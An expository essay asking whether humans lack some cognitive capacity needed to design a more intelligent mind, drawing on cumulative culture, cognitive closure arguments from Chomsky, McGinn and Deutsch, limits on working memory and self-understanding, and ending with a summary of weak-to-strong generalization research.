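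### What people learn from each other

Modern people discovered very little of what they know by themselves. In cumulative culture, generations pass on and improve knowledge, so that later ones can do things nobody could have worked out from scratch. Many animals learn from each other, but social learning alone does not make a culture cumulative.

Lind and Jon-And show with some arithmetic why this makes such a difference. An animal that can perform 10 different actions has 1,000 possible sequences of three actions, and 10 billion of ten. If only one sequence leads to food, trying them at random soon becomes hopeless as the sequences get longer. Cracking a nut with a stone takes five basic actions, which would mean 100,000 sequences to try. Young wild chimpanzees take nearly four years to learn it, even though they grow up among adults who leave nuts, stones and anvils lying around. Social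 surroundings can shorten a search enormously, because each generation can start from what the previous one found.

Chimpanzees certainly have culture of some kind. *The Evolution of Intelligence* (2013) concludes that great apes imitate and teach well enough to sustain simple cultures. Chimpanzees as a species use about 20 kinds of tools. Antoun and colleagues mention that chimpanzees extract honey from hives with several types of tool, which they must use in the right order. It is hard to believe that every chimpanzee that does this invented the whole routine, so honey extraction is some of the better evidence that chimpanzee culture is cumulative.

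A routine's complexity is not conclusive evidence that chimpanzees built it up over time, because a clever individual might still be able to invent it. To settle the question, researchers would have to show that no chimpanzee invents the skill alone, and that chimpanzees have built it up from simpler versions. Other evidence suggests that chimpanzees don't accumulate much. In the puzzle-box experiment, the chimpanzees copied simpler solutions from others but, unlike the children, did not copy the three-stage one. Chimpanzees also hardly ever use one tool to make another, as humans did to develop much of their technology.

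Human ancestors also went through a very long period with little accumulation. According to *The Evolution of Intelligence*, the handaxe remained almost the only type of tool in the archaeological record for over a million years, and its design hardly changed. *Homo erectus*, which made handaxes, had a brain at least twice the size of a living great ape's and about three quarters the size of ours. Tools made of wood or hide would mostly have rotted away, so there may have been progress that left no trace. But a brain much larger than an ape's was apparently not enough for rapid improvement.

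Later people had modern brains but no science. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* (Bentz and Dutkiewicz, 2026) examines 260 objects from caves in south-western Germany, where people lived between about 43,000 and 34,000 years ago. These people made clothes, ropes, flutes and ivory figurines, and carved rows of lines, dots and crosses on many of their belongings. Computer programs could not reliably distinguish the statistical patterns of these signs from those of the oldest protocuneiform, a forerunner of writing that appeared in Mesopotamia around 3500 BC. The signs on figurines carried more information than those on tools, so people chose them with some care. Yet the signs became no more complex over roughly 10,000 years.

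Those people could not have built a pocket calculator, but their minds almost certainly lacked nothing essential for it. Their descendants had much the same brains and built calculators after acquiring writing, mathematics and industry. Modern science is only a few centuries old, which is far too short for a new mental component to evolve and spread.

Culture cannot be the whole explanation, however. Humans must also be born with some advantage in learning, because apes that grow up with human culture do not absorb it as children do. In one study that Cantlon and Piantadosi describe, a child and a bonobo both began learning at three months old to use a keyboard of symbols and to understand speech. Over nine months of testing at about age two, the child's average utterance grew from 1.9 meaningful units to 3.2, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.2. The study compared only one child and one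 bonobo, but other language-trained apes have had similar results.

That advantage could be small, and it need not come from a new component. Suppose each generation invents one new technique and passes on a fixed share of those it already has. A group that passes on 99 percent will end up with ten times as many techniques as one that passes on 90 percent, by the same arithmetic as in Turing's comparison of minds to atomic piles. This calculation is too simple to describe a real society, since inventions also make further inventions easier, but it shows how a modest improvement in learning could lead to a vast difference in what two species know. Capacity and culture are therefore compatible explanations, and together they seem to explain more than any single ingredient researchers have proposed.

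### What this implies about a further ingredient

If apes do lack an accurate memory for order, then a mind can lack a component it would need for language and science, and might never notice the lack in daily life. Humans could lack some other component in the same way. This makes Kelly's suspicion coherent but gives little reason to think it true. One missing component in the past is almost no evidence of how many are missing now, and memory for order might have been the last one needed. It is also unclear whether apes could overcome even this lack with help. Masindi learned an order when the order had a visible effect, just as other chimpanzees could compare relations once they had tokens for them.

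If the human difference is one of capacity, a more intelligent mind may just need more of what human minds already have. People have long extended some of their capacity by writing, which Cantlon and Piantadosi describe as a way to store information outside the head and leave more room for thought. But under their theory, a shortage of capacity could also have the same effect as a missing ingredient. If slightly more capacity can bring a new type of rule within reach, a mind with slightly too little will never find that rule unaided. They accept that some rules are too long or complex for any human to understand. Writing such a rule down would help only if people could take it in piece by piece.

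Culture makes the ability to design a property of the group rather than the individual. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* uses the term "community of knowledge" for the way people benefit from knowledge that most of them do not have. Such a community might be able to design a better mind even if none of its members could do so alone, and a test of individual brains would not reveal that ability.

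But a group can get stuck too. Handaxe makers could not have known that better tools were possible, and they kept making much the same ones for tens of thousands of generations. If humanity lacked something it needed to design better minds, knowledge about minds might similarly stop growing even as people kept working on them. Human knowledge as a whole is still growing quickly, which is some evidence that people today are not in the handaxe makers' position.

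## Could there be ideas that no human can grasp?

Culture has given people many ideas that their ancestors never had, such as prime numbers. There may also be ideas that no human could form, even with unlimited learning and time. Philosophers use the term cognitive closure for cases where a mind's makeup prevents it from forming the concepts needed to solve a problem. If designing a more intelligent mind required a concept that humans cannot form, humans would lack a mental capacity needed to do it.

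### The argument from biology

In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, the linguist Noam Chomsky (2014) distinguishes problems, which people can solve in principle, from mysteries, which are beyond the human mind. Rats cannot learn to run a maze whose solution depends on prime numbers, however much they are trained, because they lack the concept of a prime number. A mystery for rats may be easy for humans, and some other intelligence might wonder why humans can't solve problems it finds simple.

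Chomsky thinks that limits on human understanding follow from ordinary biology. The genes that make a human embryo grow arms and legs also prevent it from growing wings, and an embryo with no such constraints would become a shapeless blob. He likewise expects that whatever gives a mind its abilities also limits them. He calls it a "truism" for anyone who accepts modern biology that some questions are beyond human understanding.

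The philosopher Jerry Fodor reached a similar conclusion in 1983 without relying on evolution. As Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) explain in *The end of science?*, he held that any finite thinking system has a built-in structure that limits what it can represent, so there must be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". He called the idea of a mind without such limits incoherent.

The argument these writers share has three steps:

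1. Every mind has a particular structure, which allows it to form some thoughts and not others.
2. Human minds came from evolution and have a particular structure of their own.
3. So there are thoughts that humans cannot form, and some of them are presumably true.

The fact that a mind has a fixed structure doesn't show that other minds can grasp ideas it can't. A universal machine also has a fixed structure, yet it can imitate every other computing machine. It does have limits, since no program can work out for every other program whether that program will ever stop, but all computers share this limit.

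Even if the argument is sound, it does not show which truths humans cannot grasp. They might all concern things that nobody will ever want to know. Nothing in the three steps suggests that these truths include how to design minds.

Evolutionary arguments don't settle the matter either. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that natural selection would not have favored brainpower that our ancestors didn't need. Others reply that large brains have such serious drawbacks that they would not have evolved unless they made the world intelligible. Both arguments concern the environment our ancestors lived in, and people have since learned a great deal of physics that would have been useless there. *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science* (Vlerick, 2017) calls it unwarranted to infer that some ideas are beyond human grasp merely from the fact that biology constrains science.

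### McGinn's argument about consciousness

In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn defines a type of mind as cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot enable it to grasp that property. Monkeys, for example, are presumably closed to the property of being an electron. To apply closure to a particular problem, someone has to show that humans can't solve that problem. McGinn tried to do this for the question of how brains produce consciousness.

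McGinn illustrates the idea with an imaginary "Humean mind", named after the philosopher David Hume. All of this mind's ideas are copies of things it has perceived, so it could never form a concept of atoms or explain anything that depends on them. But it might still notice that something needed explaining, and remain puzzled forever. Kelly suspects that humans are in a similar position, able to picture a greater mind but not to make one. McGinn's example shows that this combination is at least possible.

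McGinn assumes that the brain has some natural property, P, that explains consciousness. He argues that people cannot form a concept of P. Introspection shows them their experiences but not how these depend on the brain. The senses present the brain as an object in space, and he thinks no spatial property could help us understand how a brain has feelings. Scientists often introduce concepts of things they can't perceive, such as atoms, but they do so to explain their data. McGinn argues that explaining data about the brain's physical workings will only ever require more physical concepts.

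McGinn's argument is weak because it considers introspection and perception separately. Researchers can combine measurements of people's brains with reports of what those people are experiencing, and a theory of the combined data would have to mention consciousness. McGinn might say that this yields only correlations. But his challenge to imagine a perceptible property of the brain that would remove the mystery does not show that it could never yield more, because people often cannot imagine a solution until somebody finds it.

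Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, accuse McGinn of confusing two senses of "understanding". People can understand part of the world by having an accurate theory of it, and they can understand a theory by finding that it makes intuitive sense. They can do either without the other. Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy is easy to grasp but false, while quantum mechanics makes extremely accurate predictions but baffles even physicists. So McGinn's bafflement about consciousness is poor evidence that people will never have a correct theory of it. The objection is a little unfair to his 1989 paper, where the argument about data concerns whether people could form the necessary concept at all, but it is a good reply to his challenge about what we can imagine.

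If McGinn is right about consciousness, people may still have everything they need to make a more intelligent mind. A machine might be better than any human at solving problems in nearly all domains even if nobody could tell whether it was conscious or explain why. McGinn says that a large increase in general intelligence would not remove the limit on understanding consciousness. Our descendants could have much larger frontal lobes and still not understand it, as long as they formed their concepts from perception and introspection.

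He also distinguishes problems that only some minds can solve from problems that no possible mind could solve. Arithmetic is the first kind, since humans can do it but armadillos can't. He leaves open which kind the problem of consciousness is. If no mind could solve it, humans would be no worse off than any other designer of minds.

### Are humans universal explainers?

The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view. In his book *The Beginning of Infinity* he claims that humans can explain anything that can be explained, which makes them "universal explainers". The argument people usually draw from his work goes like this:

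1. A universal machine can carry out any computation that any other machine can, given enough time and memory.
2. According to the best current physics, such a machine can simulate any physical process, including whatever happens in a brain.
3. A person with a pencil and enough paper can follow a universal machine's instructions, and so can carry out any computation.
4. Other minds can therefore exceed ours only in speed and memory, and people can use computers to get more of both.
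5. So people can understand anything that any mind can understand.

In the interview *The Deutsch Files II* (Naval, 2024), Deutsch applies the fourth step to aliens. He says they might have computers with more speed and memory than ours, "but that's it".

The first four steps are fairly strong if we ignore practical limits, but the fifth does not follow from them. An ordinary laptop is also universal, apart from its finite memory, and with the wrong software it understands nothing. Deutsch himself distinguishes calculation from understanding. He describes dominoes arranged so that one of them never falls, because of a fact about prime numbers. Somebody could predict this by working out every collision and still learn nothing about prime numbers.

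A person can understand how to do a calculation but not live long enough to finish it. The obvious way to check whether 2,305,843,009,213,693,951 (2⁶¹ − 1) is prime is to divide it by every odd number up to its square root, which is about 1.5 billion. That means roughly 759 million divisions. At one a minute, without sleep, they would take more than 1,400 years.

The Lucas–Lehmer test is a much quicker method for numbers of the form 2ᵖ − 1, where p is an odd prime. It starts with 4. Each round squares the current number, subtracts 2, and keeps the remainder after dividing by the number being tested. The number being tested is prime if the result after p − 2 rounds is 0, and otherwise it is not. For 31, which is 2⁵ − 1, the three results are 14, 8 and 0, so 31 is prime. For 2⁶¹ − 1 there are 59 rounds, which would take 118 hours at two hours each. The last result is again 0, so 2⁶¹ − 1 is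 prime.

Given unlimited time, both methods give the right answer, so the theory of universal machines provides no reason to prefer the second. But only the second is useful within a human lifetime, and somebody had to discover it. A clerk who carried out all 59 rounds would learn that the number was prime but not why the test works, while a mathematician can understand the proof behind the test without ever carrying it out on a large number. Universality means that people could do either calculation with enough time, but it doesn't guarantee that they will find the shortcut or that every hard question has one.

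Deutsch can accept all this, because his claim is about the ability to create new explanations, which he thinks goes beyond the ability to compute. But then his argument can no longer rest mainly on the universal machine, and he needs a separate reason to believe that this ability has no limits. He also says in the interview that nobody knows how people create knowledge. If so, it is hard to be confident that the ability is universal.

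The online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* includes further objections to using paper as extra memory. One contributor mentions the Ackermann function, A, which has a short definition but grows very fast. A(4, 2) has 19,729 digits, and A(4, 3) has far more digits than the observable universe has atoms. The contributor says they could probably compute A(5, 5) with an infinite notebook and infinite time, but thinks this would have little to do with understanding the result. Another objection is that nobody has an infinite notebook, so some theories may be too large for any person to hold.

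Perhaps the understanding would belong to the person and the paper together. The discussion compares this to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions. If a person simulated a superior mind by hand, any understanding would seem to belong to that mind and not to the person. Kelly doubts that people can produce a superior mind, but this person would have produced one, though a very slow one. However, someone would first have to find its program, just as von Neumann's constructor needs an instruction to follow.

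### Tools, notation and groups

Boudry, Vlerick and colleagues have a more modest reply to the pessimists, which doesn't depend on universal machines. They argue that it is a mistake to ask what a single unaided brain can understand, because people have extended their brains with instruments, writing, mathematics and each other. Film can record ultraviolet light, which human eyes can't detect, in a form they can see. Computers can do the calculations needed to model the climate, which no scientist could do in their head. And the scientific community understands every detail of how physicists discovered the Higgs boson particle in 2012, though probably no single scientist does.

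They use the tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube, to show how notation can go beyond imagination. Nobody can picture a tesseract as they can picture a cube, but anyone can work out how many edges it has. A cube has 8 corners and 12 edges, and sliding it in a fourth direction, at right angles to the other three, forms a tesseract. The cubes at the start and finish have 24 edges between them, and each of the 8 corners traces one more as it moves, which makes 32. The same reasoning gives 24 square faces.

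Chomsky interprets this kind of achievement differently. When Isaac Newton proposed that bodies attract each other across empty space, he thought it absurd that one thing could act on another without contact. Later scientists grew used to the idea. In Chomsky's view, they still could not understand the world in the way Galileo had hoped to, so they settled for theories they could understand. He may be right that something was lost, but engineers can calculate a satellite's orbit without that kind of understanding, and someone who wanted to design a mind might not need it either.

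Intuition can also improve. Boudry and colleagues describe how students of quantum mechanics begin by trusting the mathematics and calculating even trivial results. Experts often know roughly what answer to expect before they calculate it. People also build analogies on other analogies. The physicist Ernest Rutherford compared the atom to the solar system, which had once been hard to understand. Newton had helped explain it by comparing an orbiting planet to a cannonball fired from a very high mountain.

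To show how easily predictions of closure can fail, Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens might have noted that humans had evolved among medium-sized objects moving at low speeds, and concluded that they would never understand curved space-time without a change in their biology. The aliens would have been wrong, since people have come to understand it with much the same brains.

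This is a strong objection to anyone who infers closure directly from the history of the brain. It is much weaker evidence that humans have no limits, because we can list only the ideas people have managed to form, and that list would be just as impressive if there were other ideas no human could ever have. Boudry and colleagues also suggest, only as a possibility, that animal minds are like adding machines and human minds like universal computers, which closely resembles Kelly's universal threshold.

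Boudry and colleagues mainly demand that anyone who calls a problem a permanent mystery show that no possible combination of tools will ever help. Nobody could show this, because nobody knows what tools people will invent. The demand is reasonable for McGinn, who says confidently that people will never solve a particular problem. But a limit may exist even if nobody can prove it, and Boudry and colleagues accept that some parts of reality may remain out of reach.

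Film translates ultraviolet light into something the eye can detect. Mathematics often does the same for ideas, as when it reduces a question about four dimensions to counting corners. The disagreement is about whether every idea can be translated this way. Chomsky points out that an infinite range need not include everything. English, for example, has infinitely many sentences, but none of them is in Greek. But English speakers can translate Greek sentences or learn Greek, so his example doesn't show that some ideas can't be translated into human terms.

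Boudry and colleagues expect any limit people meet to be more like a swamp than a wall, with each advance harder than the last but none impossible. In practice, this can be almost as bad as a wall. If the first advance took a year and each later one took 10 percent longer than the one before, fifty advances would take about 1,160 years and a hundred would take about 138,000. People could keep up the pace by devoting more and more effort to the work, but not forever. *At the Frontier of Knowledge* (2010) adds that people may need to solve some problems to preserve the conditions that let them work on any problems. If they take too long over one of these, they may never solve it.

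### Can the step to abstract thought happen only once?

The writer Magnus Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, thinks it is misleading to liken the gap between future machines and humans to the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Humans have symbolic language, and with it science, while chimpanzees have neither. Humans also improve on their ancestors' technology, which he thinks no other animal does. He describes both as steps from zero to one. Humans can improve their physics, for example, but they cannot repeat the step from having none to having some. On this view, a greater mind would know more than we do but would not be as incomprehensible to us as we are to chimpanzees.

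The economist Robin Hanson makes a similar point in a passage that Vinding quotes. Hanson says goldfish don't understand humans mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. Humans can think abstractly and already have sciences of the mind, so they should be able to understand much about a wide variety of possible minds, including some far more capable than their own. The writer Ramez Naam gives the example of a computer built around a star. People can already use physics to calculate limits on how much it could compute, and they can use the speed of light to calculate how long it would need to exchange messages with another such computer.

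These examples show that people can describe a greater mind from the outside. Chimpanzees can't do this, but designing such a mind takes much more. Someone who knows the rules of chess and the speed of a chess computer can calculate the maximum number of positions it could examine in a given time, but not which move it will choose or how to build a better computer.

A harder problem for Vinding is that a chimpanzee could not have foreseen the step to abstract thought. If there is another step of the same size, humans may be just as unable to imagine it. He could reply that chimpanzees can't ask whether they are missing something, and that humans can because they have already taken the step that matters. This reply has some force, because people can at least refer to ideas they don't have, with phrases such as "whatever theory a much larger mind would use". But the Humean mind could perhaps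 do that too, and it would still never form the idea of an atom.

Other first steps may remain, even though nobody can, by definition, take the same one twice. Writing was a step from zero to one for people who could already speak, as was mathematical proof for people who could already count. Neither group could have described the new ability well beforehand. Vinding himself stresses that the great change came gradually, through culture, long after humans and chimpanzees had separated. That makes it harder to be sure that humans have already taken the last such step.

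He also uses chess to argue that the best humans may be close to the upper limit of ability. An early beginner has a standard rating of around 300, the highest human rating is 2,882, and he cites estimates of about 3,600 for perfect play. The best human would then be much closer to perfect play than to a beginner. But chess ratings depend only on the results of games between players. If perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as most experts believe, even a perfect player can't be rated far above a very good one. No similar limit on ability is known in mathematics or engineering.

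### Does human mathematics show human limits?

Some limits apply to every mind. In *Physical limits of inference*, the physicist David Wolpert (2007) proved several that hold for any physical device that observes, predicts or remembers things, whatever the laws of physics. One result contradicts, in a limited sense, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's claim that a mind with enough knowledge of the present could predict the future without error. The result holds even in a universe without chaos or quantum effects. Limits like these don't put humans at a disadvantage relative to other makers of minds. Vlerick and Boudry would not count them as cognitive closure, because cognitive closure has to come from the makeup of a particular kind of mind.

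Wolpert returned to the subject in a 2022 essay on what people can know about things they cannot imagine. He asked whether human mathematics might be deeply limited because people formulate it in human language. Mathematicians write with finite strings of symbols, and all the finite strings in a given notation can be put in an endless list. In the nineteenth century, Georg Cantor proved that no such list can include all the real numbers, the numbers with finite or infinite decimal expansions. Any given notation therefore leaves most real numbers without a name. This limits human mathematics, but it would also limit any other mind that writes in finite strings.

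Proof length may be a better place to look for a specifically human limit. People mostly know theorems whose proofs are short enough to find and check, but some short theorems have only enormously long proofs. For a system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic, there is no formula for calculating, from the length of any theorem, a maximum length for its shortest proof. If there were, we could find out whether any statement was a theorem by checking every possible proof up to that length, and logicians showed in the 1930s that no procedure can do this for every statement. However much a mind can read, some theorems that it can state in a few lines will have no proof short enough for it to read.

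A mind with more memory and patience would get further in mathematics, so human mathematics probably reflects our limits in both. It is harder to tell whether mathematicians also lack concepts that another kind of mind would have, because we have no mathematics developed independently of humans to compare with ours. The two kinds of limit can also look alike. Gödel showed in 1936 that a stronger formal system can make some proofs drastically shorter, so when mathematicians can't find a manageable proof of something true, they may need either more time or an axiom that nobody has thought of.

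## What would the missing capacity look like?

If nobody can say what humans might be missing, nobody can check whether they are missing it. But the definition of a special ingredient already rules out a great deal. A capacity that humans lack would stop them from making a more intelligent mind only if it met four conditions:

- The task requires it.
- Notes, instruments and computers can't do its job.
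- More people and more time can't do its job.
- People can't get the same result by setting up a search.

Most human limitations fail at least one of these tests. People can't see bacteria with the naked eye, but they have microscopes. Nobody lives long enough to see a comet return after 300 years, but astronomers leave records for their successors. Farmers didn't know that genes existed, but they bred better wheat for thousands of years through a kind of search. The maker does have to be able to run the search, though. Evolution produced humans from earlier apes, but no ape directed it, so it doesn't show that apes can do without whatever they lack.

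The conditions also suggest how to test a candidate: give people the substitute and see whether they still fail.

### Keeping track of enough parts

A mind has many parts that affect one another, and a person can think about only a few things at once. Among n parts there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairwise interactions, so seven parts have 21 and 50 parts have 1,225. Three or more parts can also interact in ways that can't be found by studying pairs. If every group of two or more is counted, seven parts have 120 possible interactions and 50 have more than a million billion.

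Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998) argue in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity* that the number of items matters less than how many variables a person has to consider together in a single step. Someone's choice of restaurant might depend only on how much money they have, so there are two variables, the money and the choice. If the choice also depends on how important the occasion is and how hungry they are, and each of these factors changes the effect of the others, they have to consider four variables together. Halford and colleagues put the human limit at about one such four-way relation at a time.

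Graeme Halford and other colleagues later tested this limit in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). They asked 30 academics to complete descriptions of bar graphs that showed interactions between several variables. The problems were hard to divide into smaller ones. Participants were slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and they did no better than chance on five-way interactions. The University of Queensland (2005) reported one comment on the four-way problems: "Everything fell apart and I had to go back".

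Chimpanzees seem to reach their limit sooner. According to Halford and colleagues, those with a lot of experience of symbols can handle relations between two things, such as working out that a knife goes with an intact object and a cut one. Children can usually relate three variables from about the age of five. Before about 11, they find it hard to predict which way a balance will tip, because this depends on four variables, a weight and a distance on each side.

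People can get around their limit on variables by breaking a problem into steps or treating several things as one. Without these methods, humans would differ from apes only in having room for one or two more variables, and a better mind might need room for a few more still. Halford and colleagues discuss a puzzle that is surprisingly hard to do in one's head: if five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? It is easier to work through in steps on paper. The day before yesterday is today minus two, so five days later is today plus three. If that is Friday, today is Tuesday and tomorrow is Wednesday.

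Whether this works for something as complicated as a mind depends on how the mind's parts interact. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the American social scientist Herbert Simon (1962) called a system "nearly decomposable" if its parts form groups, and parts interact strongly within a group but weakly across groups. He imagined a building with thick walls between its rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperature evens out within each room in hours but takes days to even out across the building. Someone studying one room over a few hours can therefore ignore the other rooms, and someone studying the whole building over several days needs only one thermometer per room.

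Grouping parts reduces the number of interactions to study. Fifty parts have 1,225 pairs, but if they form ten groups of five, there are 10 pairs inside each group and 45 pairs of groups, for a total of 145. Nobody has to think about more than one group at a time, and the ten groups can be combined into larger ones.

Simon also explained why complex things in nature often have this structure. In his example, two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches of 1,000 parts, and whenever the phone rings, whatever they are assembling falls apart. Tempus loses the whole watch. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so he loses at most the unit he is working on. If there is a 1 percent chance of a call each time either of them adds a part, Tempus will finish about 43 watches per million attempts and take about 2,000 times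 as long per watch as Hora. (Simon's rougher estimate was 4,000.) Unstable intermediate forms don't last in evolution either, so the complex systems that had time to evolve should mostly consist of units within units. Brains evolved, which is some reason to expect that people can study them in pieces.

Simon wrote that if some important systems are complex but don't divide into groups, people may fail to understand them or even to notice them. The philosopher Paul Cilliers, who introduced a reprint of Simon's paper, thought the assumption of near-decomposability "a little optimistic". Complex systems also have connections that cut across the groups, and the effects of those connections are hard to predict.

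Dividing a problem into parts can fail badly. Suppose a lamp has five switches and is on whenever an odd number of them are up. Someone who can see only four switches learns nothing about whether it is on, and studying the switches in pairs would never help. A complete list of the combinations has 32 lines, but with 50 switches it would have more than a million billion, far too many to write down. More people wouldn't help much either, since 50 colleagues form 1,225 pairs who may need to talk, and each person can hold only one conversation at a time. The problem becomes easy once someone notices that it only matters whether the number of switches that are up is odd or even, but some systems may have no such rule.

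A limited span of attention would block humans completely only if every more intelligent mind were like a huge lamp of this kind with no simple rule. A designer needs to understand only one mind that is better than a human's and can be divided into workable parts. If people were up against this limit, they would find that parts that worked separately kept failing together, that each repair caused new faults, and that larger teams got no further than small ones. Engineers meet all these problems in ordinary projects, many of which they still finish. Human attention is limited, but notes and colleagues make up for so much of the limit that a wider span is a poor candidate for the missing capacity.

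### Understanding one's own mind

Perhaps people would have to understand their own minds before they could improve on them. According to a well-known saying, if the human brain were simple enough for people to understand, they would be too simple to understand it. Garson O'Toole (2016), in *Modern Adage*, traced the saying to a 1977 book by George Edgin Pugh, who credited his father, Emerson Pugh, and dated the remark to around 1938. Today in Science History's *Emerson M. Pugh Quotes* identifies Emerson Pugh as a physicist. Others have credited the biologist Lyall Watson.

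A more complex brain is harder to understand, but it may also be better at understanding. The saying is true only if the difficulty always exceeds the ability, and nothing in it shows that this must be so.

The economist Friedrich Hayek, in *The Sensory Order* (1952), tried to prove something close to this premise. He argued that explaining a thing means modeling it in the brain, which involves sorting its elements into classes. A machine that sorts objects by length has to respond to many different lengths, although each object has only one. If objects differ in ten yes-or-no properties, a machine that sorts them by all ten has to distinguish 1,024 combinations. Hayek concluded that a classifier must be more complex than the things it classifies, so no brain can fully explain a brain as complex as itself.

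One of his own illustrations suggests a way around this. A calculating machine that can show numbers only up to 999,999,999 can't show how many different calculations it can do, since there are 250,000,000,000,000,000 additions of two different numbers alone. But someone with a pencil could use the same machine to work out this figure a few digits at a time. The limit applies to what the machine can show at once, and people rarely have to explain something complicated all at once.

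Hayek's limit applies only to explaining in detail what a brain will do. He thought that people could learn the general principle on which brains work, just as many people know roughly how a steam engine works. He accepted that this knowledge might be enough to build a machine that fully reproduced what the brain does and could predict its behaviour. He compared this to building a calculating machine, whose makers know what rules it will follow but not what answers it will give. So even if no brain can fully explain itself, this would stop humans from making a better mind only if they needed a detailed explanation of their own to do it. Hayek did not think they needed one even to reproduce a brain, which sounds harder.

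In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy writes of a "complexity barrier" to self-understanding. He points out that a squirrel can't understand how a squirrel's brain works, and that human programmers have access to their own source code, DNA, without understanding how it produces their intelligence. He adds that the intelligence a system needs to understand itself might grow exponentially with its complexity, so a system that could analyse itself completely might lose that ability by improving. This would supply what Pugh's saying lacks, but Yampolskiy offers it only as a possibility.

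The squirrel is a misleading example because it doesn't understand a worm's brain or a mousetrap either. It lacks science, so its failure to understand its own brain isn't evidence of a special difficulty with self-understanding. If there were a barrier to self-understanding at the human level, people should be able to explain simpler brains completely and get stuck only as they approached their own. Neuroscientists can't yet fully explain a mouse's brain, so their failure to explain the human brain isn't evidence of such a barrier.

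Yampolskiy also sketches a proof that no program can deliberately make itself able to solve a problem it can't solve now. If it could, he argues, the changes would be part of its way of solving the problem, so it could have solved the problem all along. This confuses what a program can do now with what it can become able to do. By the same reasoning, anyone who could learn to swim could already swim. Yampolskiy seems not to rely on the proof. In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), where he repeated his remark about the complexity barrier, he concluded that the arguments against an intelligence explosion may be weaker than they first appear.

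All human brains have nearly the same design, yet some people are far more intelligent than others, so designers might only need to find the small differences that make some people brilliant and take them further. People have also used this similarity to argue that AI will quickly go from matching the least intelligent humans to matching the most intelligent.

In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, written for the research project AI Impacts, Katja Grace (2015) argues that the variation among humans shows very little about how hard it is to improve a mind by design. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some do hundreds of miles an hour and others hardly move. If a car is slow because its fuel tank is broken, an afternoon's work might fix it, because nearly all the design work for a fast car has already been done. But someone whose homemade car is just as slow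 may be two centuries of engineering away from a fast one.

Less intelligent people may likewise have the same design with more faults in it. Harmful mutations keep appearing as natural selection removes them, which would produce a range of intelligence no matter how hard the design was to improve. Grace allows that we could learn more from the variation if we knew its causes, or if the harm a mutation does were closely related to how hard it is to design a small improvement.

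Her argument undermines optimism based on human variation, but it doesn't support Kelly, because it doesn't show that improvement is hard. It even leaves open a modest way to succeed without a new design, by finding and repairing harmful mutations. If everyone carries some, a brain with none might be more intelligent than any that has ever existed, though nobody knows how much difference the repairs would make.

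### Knowing a better mind when one appears

The ability to recognize a better mind is a more serious candidate for the missing capacity, because search also depends on someone or something to pick out the better variants. People who could produce many possible minds but couldn't tell which were better than their own might throw away the best ones.

Plato's *Meno* raises the puzzle of how anyone can recognise the answer to a question without already knowing it. Simon replied that people can describe a result without knowing how to reach it. Most people would have to search for a number that gives 1,369 when multiplied by itself, but they can check that 37 is right with a single multiplication. So a judge can be much less able than the mind being judged wherever there is a checkable signal, such as a won game.

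Being able to recognise a finished superior mind may not be enough to design one. Simon describes a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A thief who tried combinations at random would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief needs about 500. A designer who could not tell a slightly better attempt from a slightly worse one would be like a thief whose safe doesn't click.

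Other abilities are hard to judge even after the work is finished. A plan for a country's economy might take decades to show results, and nobody would know what a different plan would have done. A proof may be too long for anyone to read. Yampolskiy asks how to compare a program that is better at chess with one that is better at poker, and says that nobody has solved the problem of testing intelligence above one's own level. Judging one's own work is sometimes no easier than producing it. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which language models reviewing their own reasoning without outside feedback could not correct their errors and often made their answers worse.

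A chimpanzee can presumably see that a person has opened a box that it couldn't open, but not that a person has proved a theorem. So chimpanzees can recognise greater ability in some domains, and their failure to design minds must have other causes as well. Humans can judge ability in far more domains. If they still lacked a form of judgement needed to design smarter minds, machines would keep improving in domains where people could check the results. In other domains, machines would stall near the human level or only get better at impressing people.

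Researchers have studied part of this problem by having a weaker AI model teach a stronger one. They train the weak model on correct answers and use it to label new examples, mistakes included. The strong model, or student, then learns from those labels. For comparison, the researchers train another copy of the strong model on correct answers, to see how well the student could have done. They often report the "performance gap recovered":

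PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The copy that learned from correct answers provides the best possible score. If the teacher scores 60 percent, that copy scores 90 percent, and the student scores 75 percent, then the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and the copy.

Burns and colleagues made weak-to-strong generalization well known in 2023. This is the effect in which strong students can outperform their weak teachers. *DC-W2S* (2026), summarising their work, attributes the effect to the students' better internal representations of the material.

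A student can learn more from a teacher than the teacher knows. Suppose a teacher labels 70 percent of examples correctly and its errors fall at random. Most of the labels will be right for every kind of question, so a student that looks for the general pattern could end up with no errors. Now suppose another teacher is also right 70 percent of the time, but always gets the same three out of ten kinds of question wrong. A student can't tell from the labels that these answers are wrong, so it is likely to learn them too. This is why *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) recommends choosing weak teachers by what the student inherits from them.

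Mathematical results suggest the same. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that the student improves at first and then stalls at a level set by the teacher's bias. It also reports tests on hundreds of versions of language models saved at different stages of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of text. In these tests, the ability to outdo a weak teacher emerged fairly suddenly during pre-training. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) likewise explains the effect as the teacher drawing out knowledge that the student already has.

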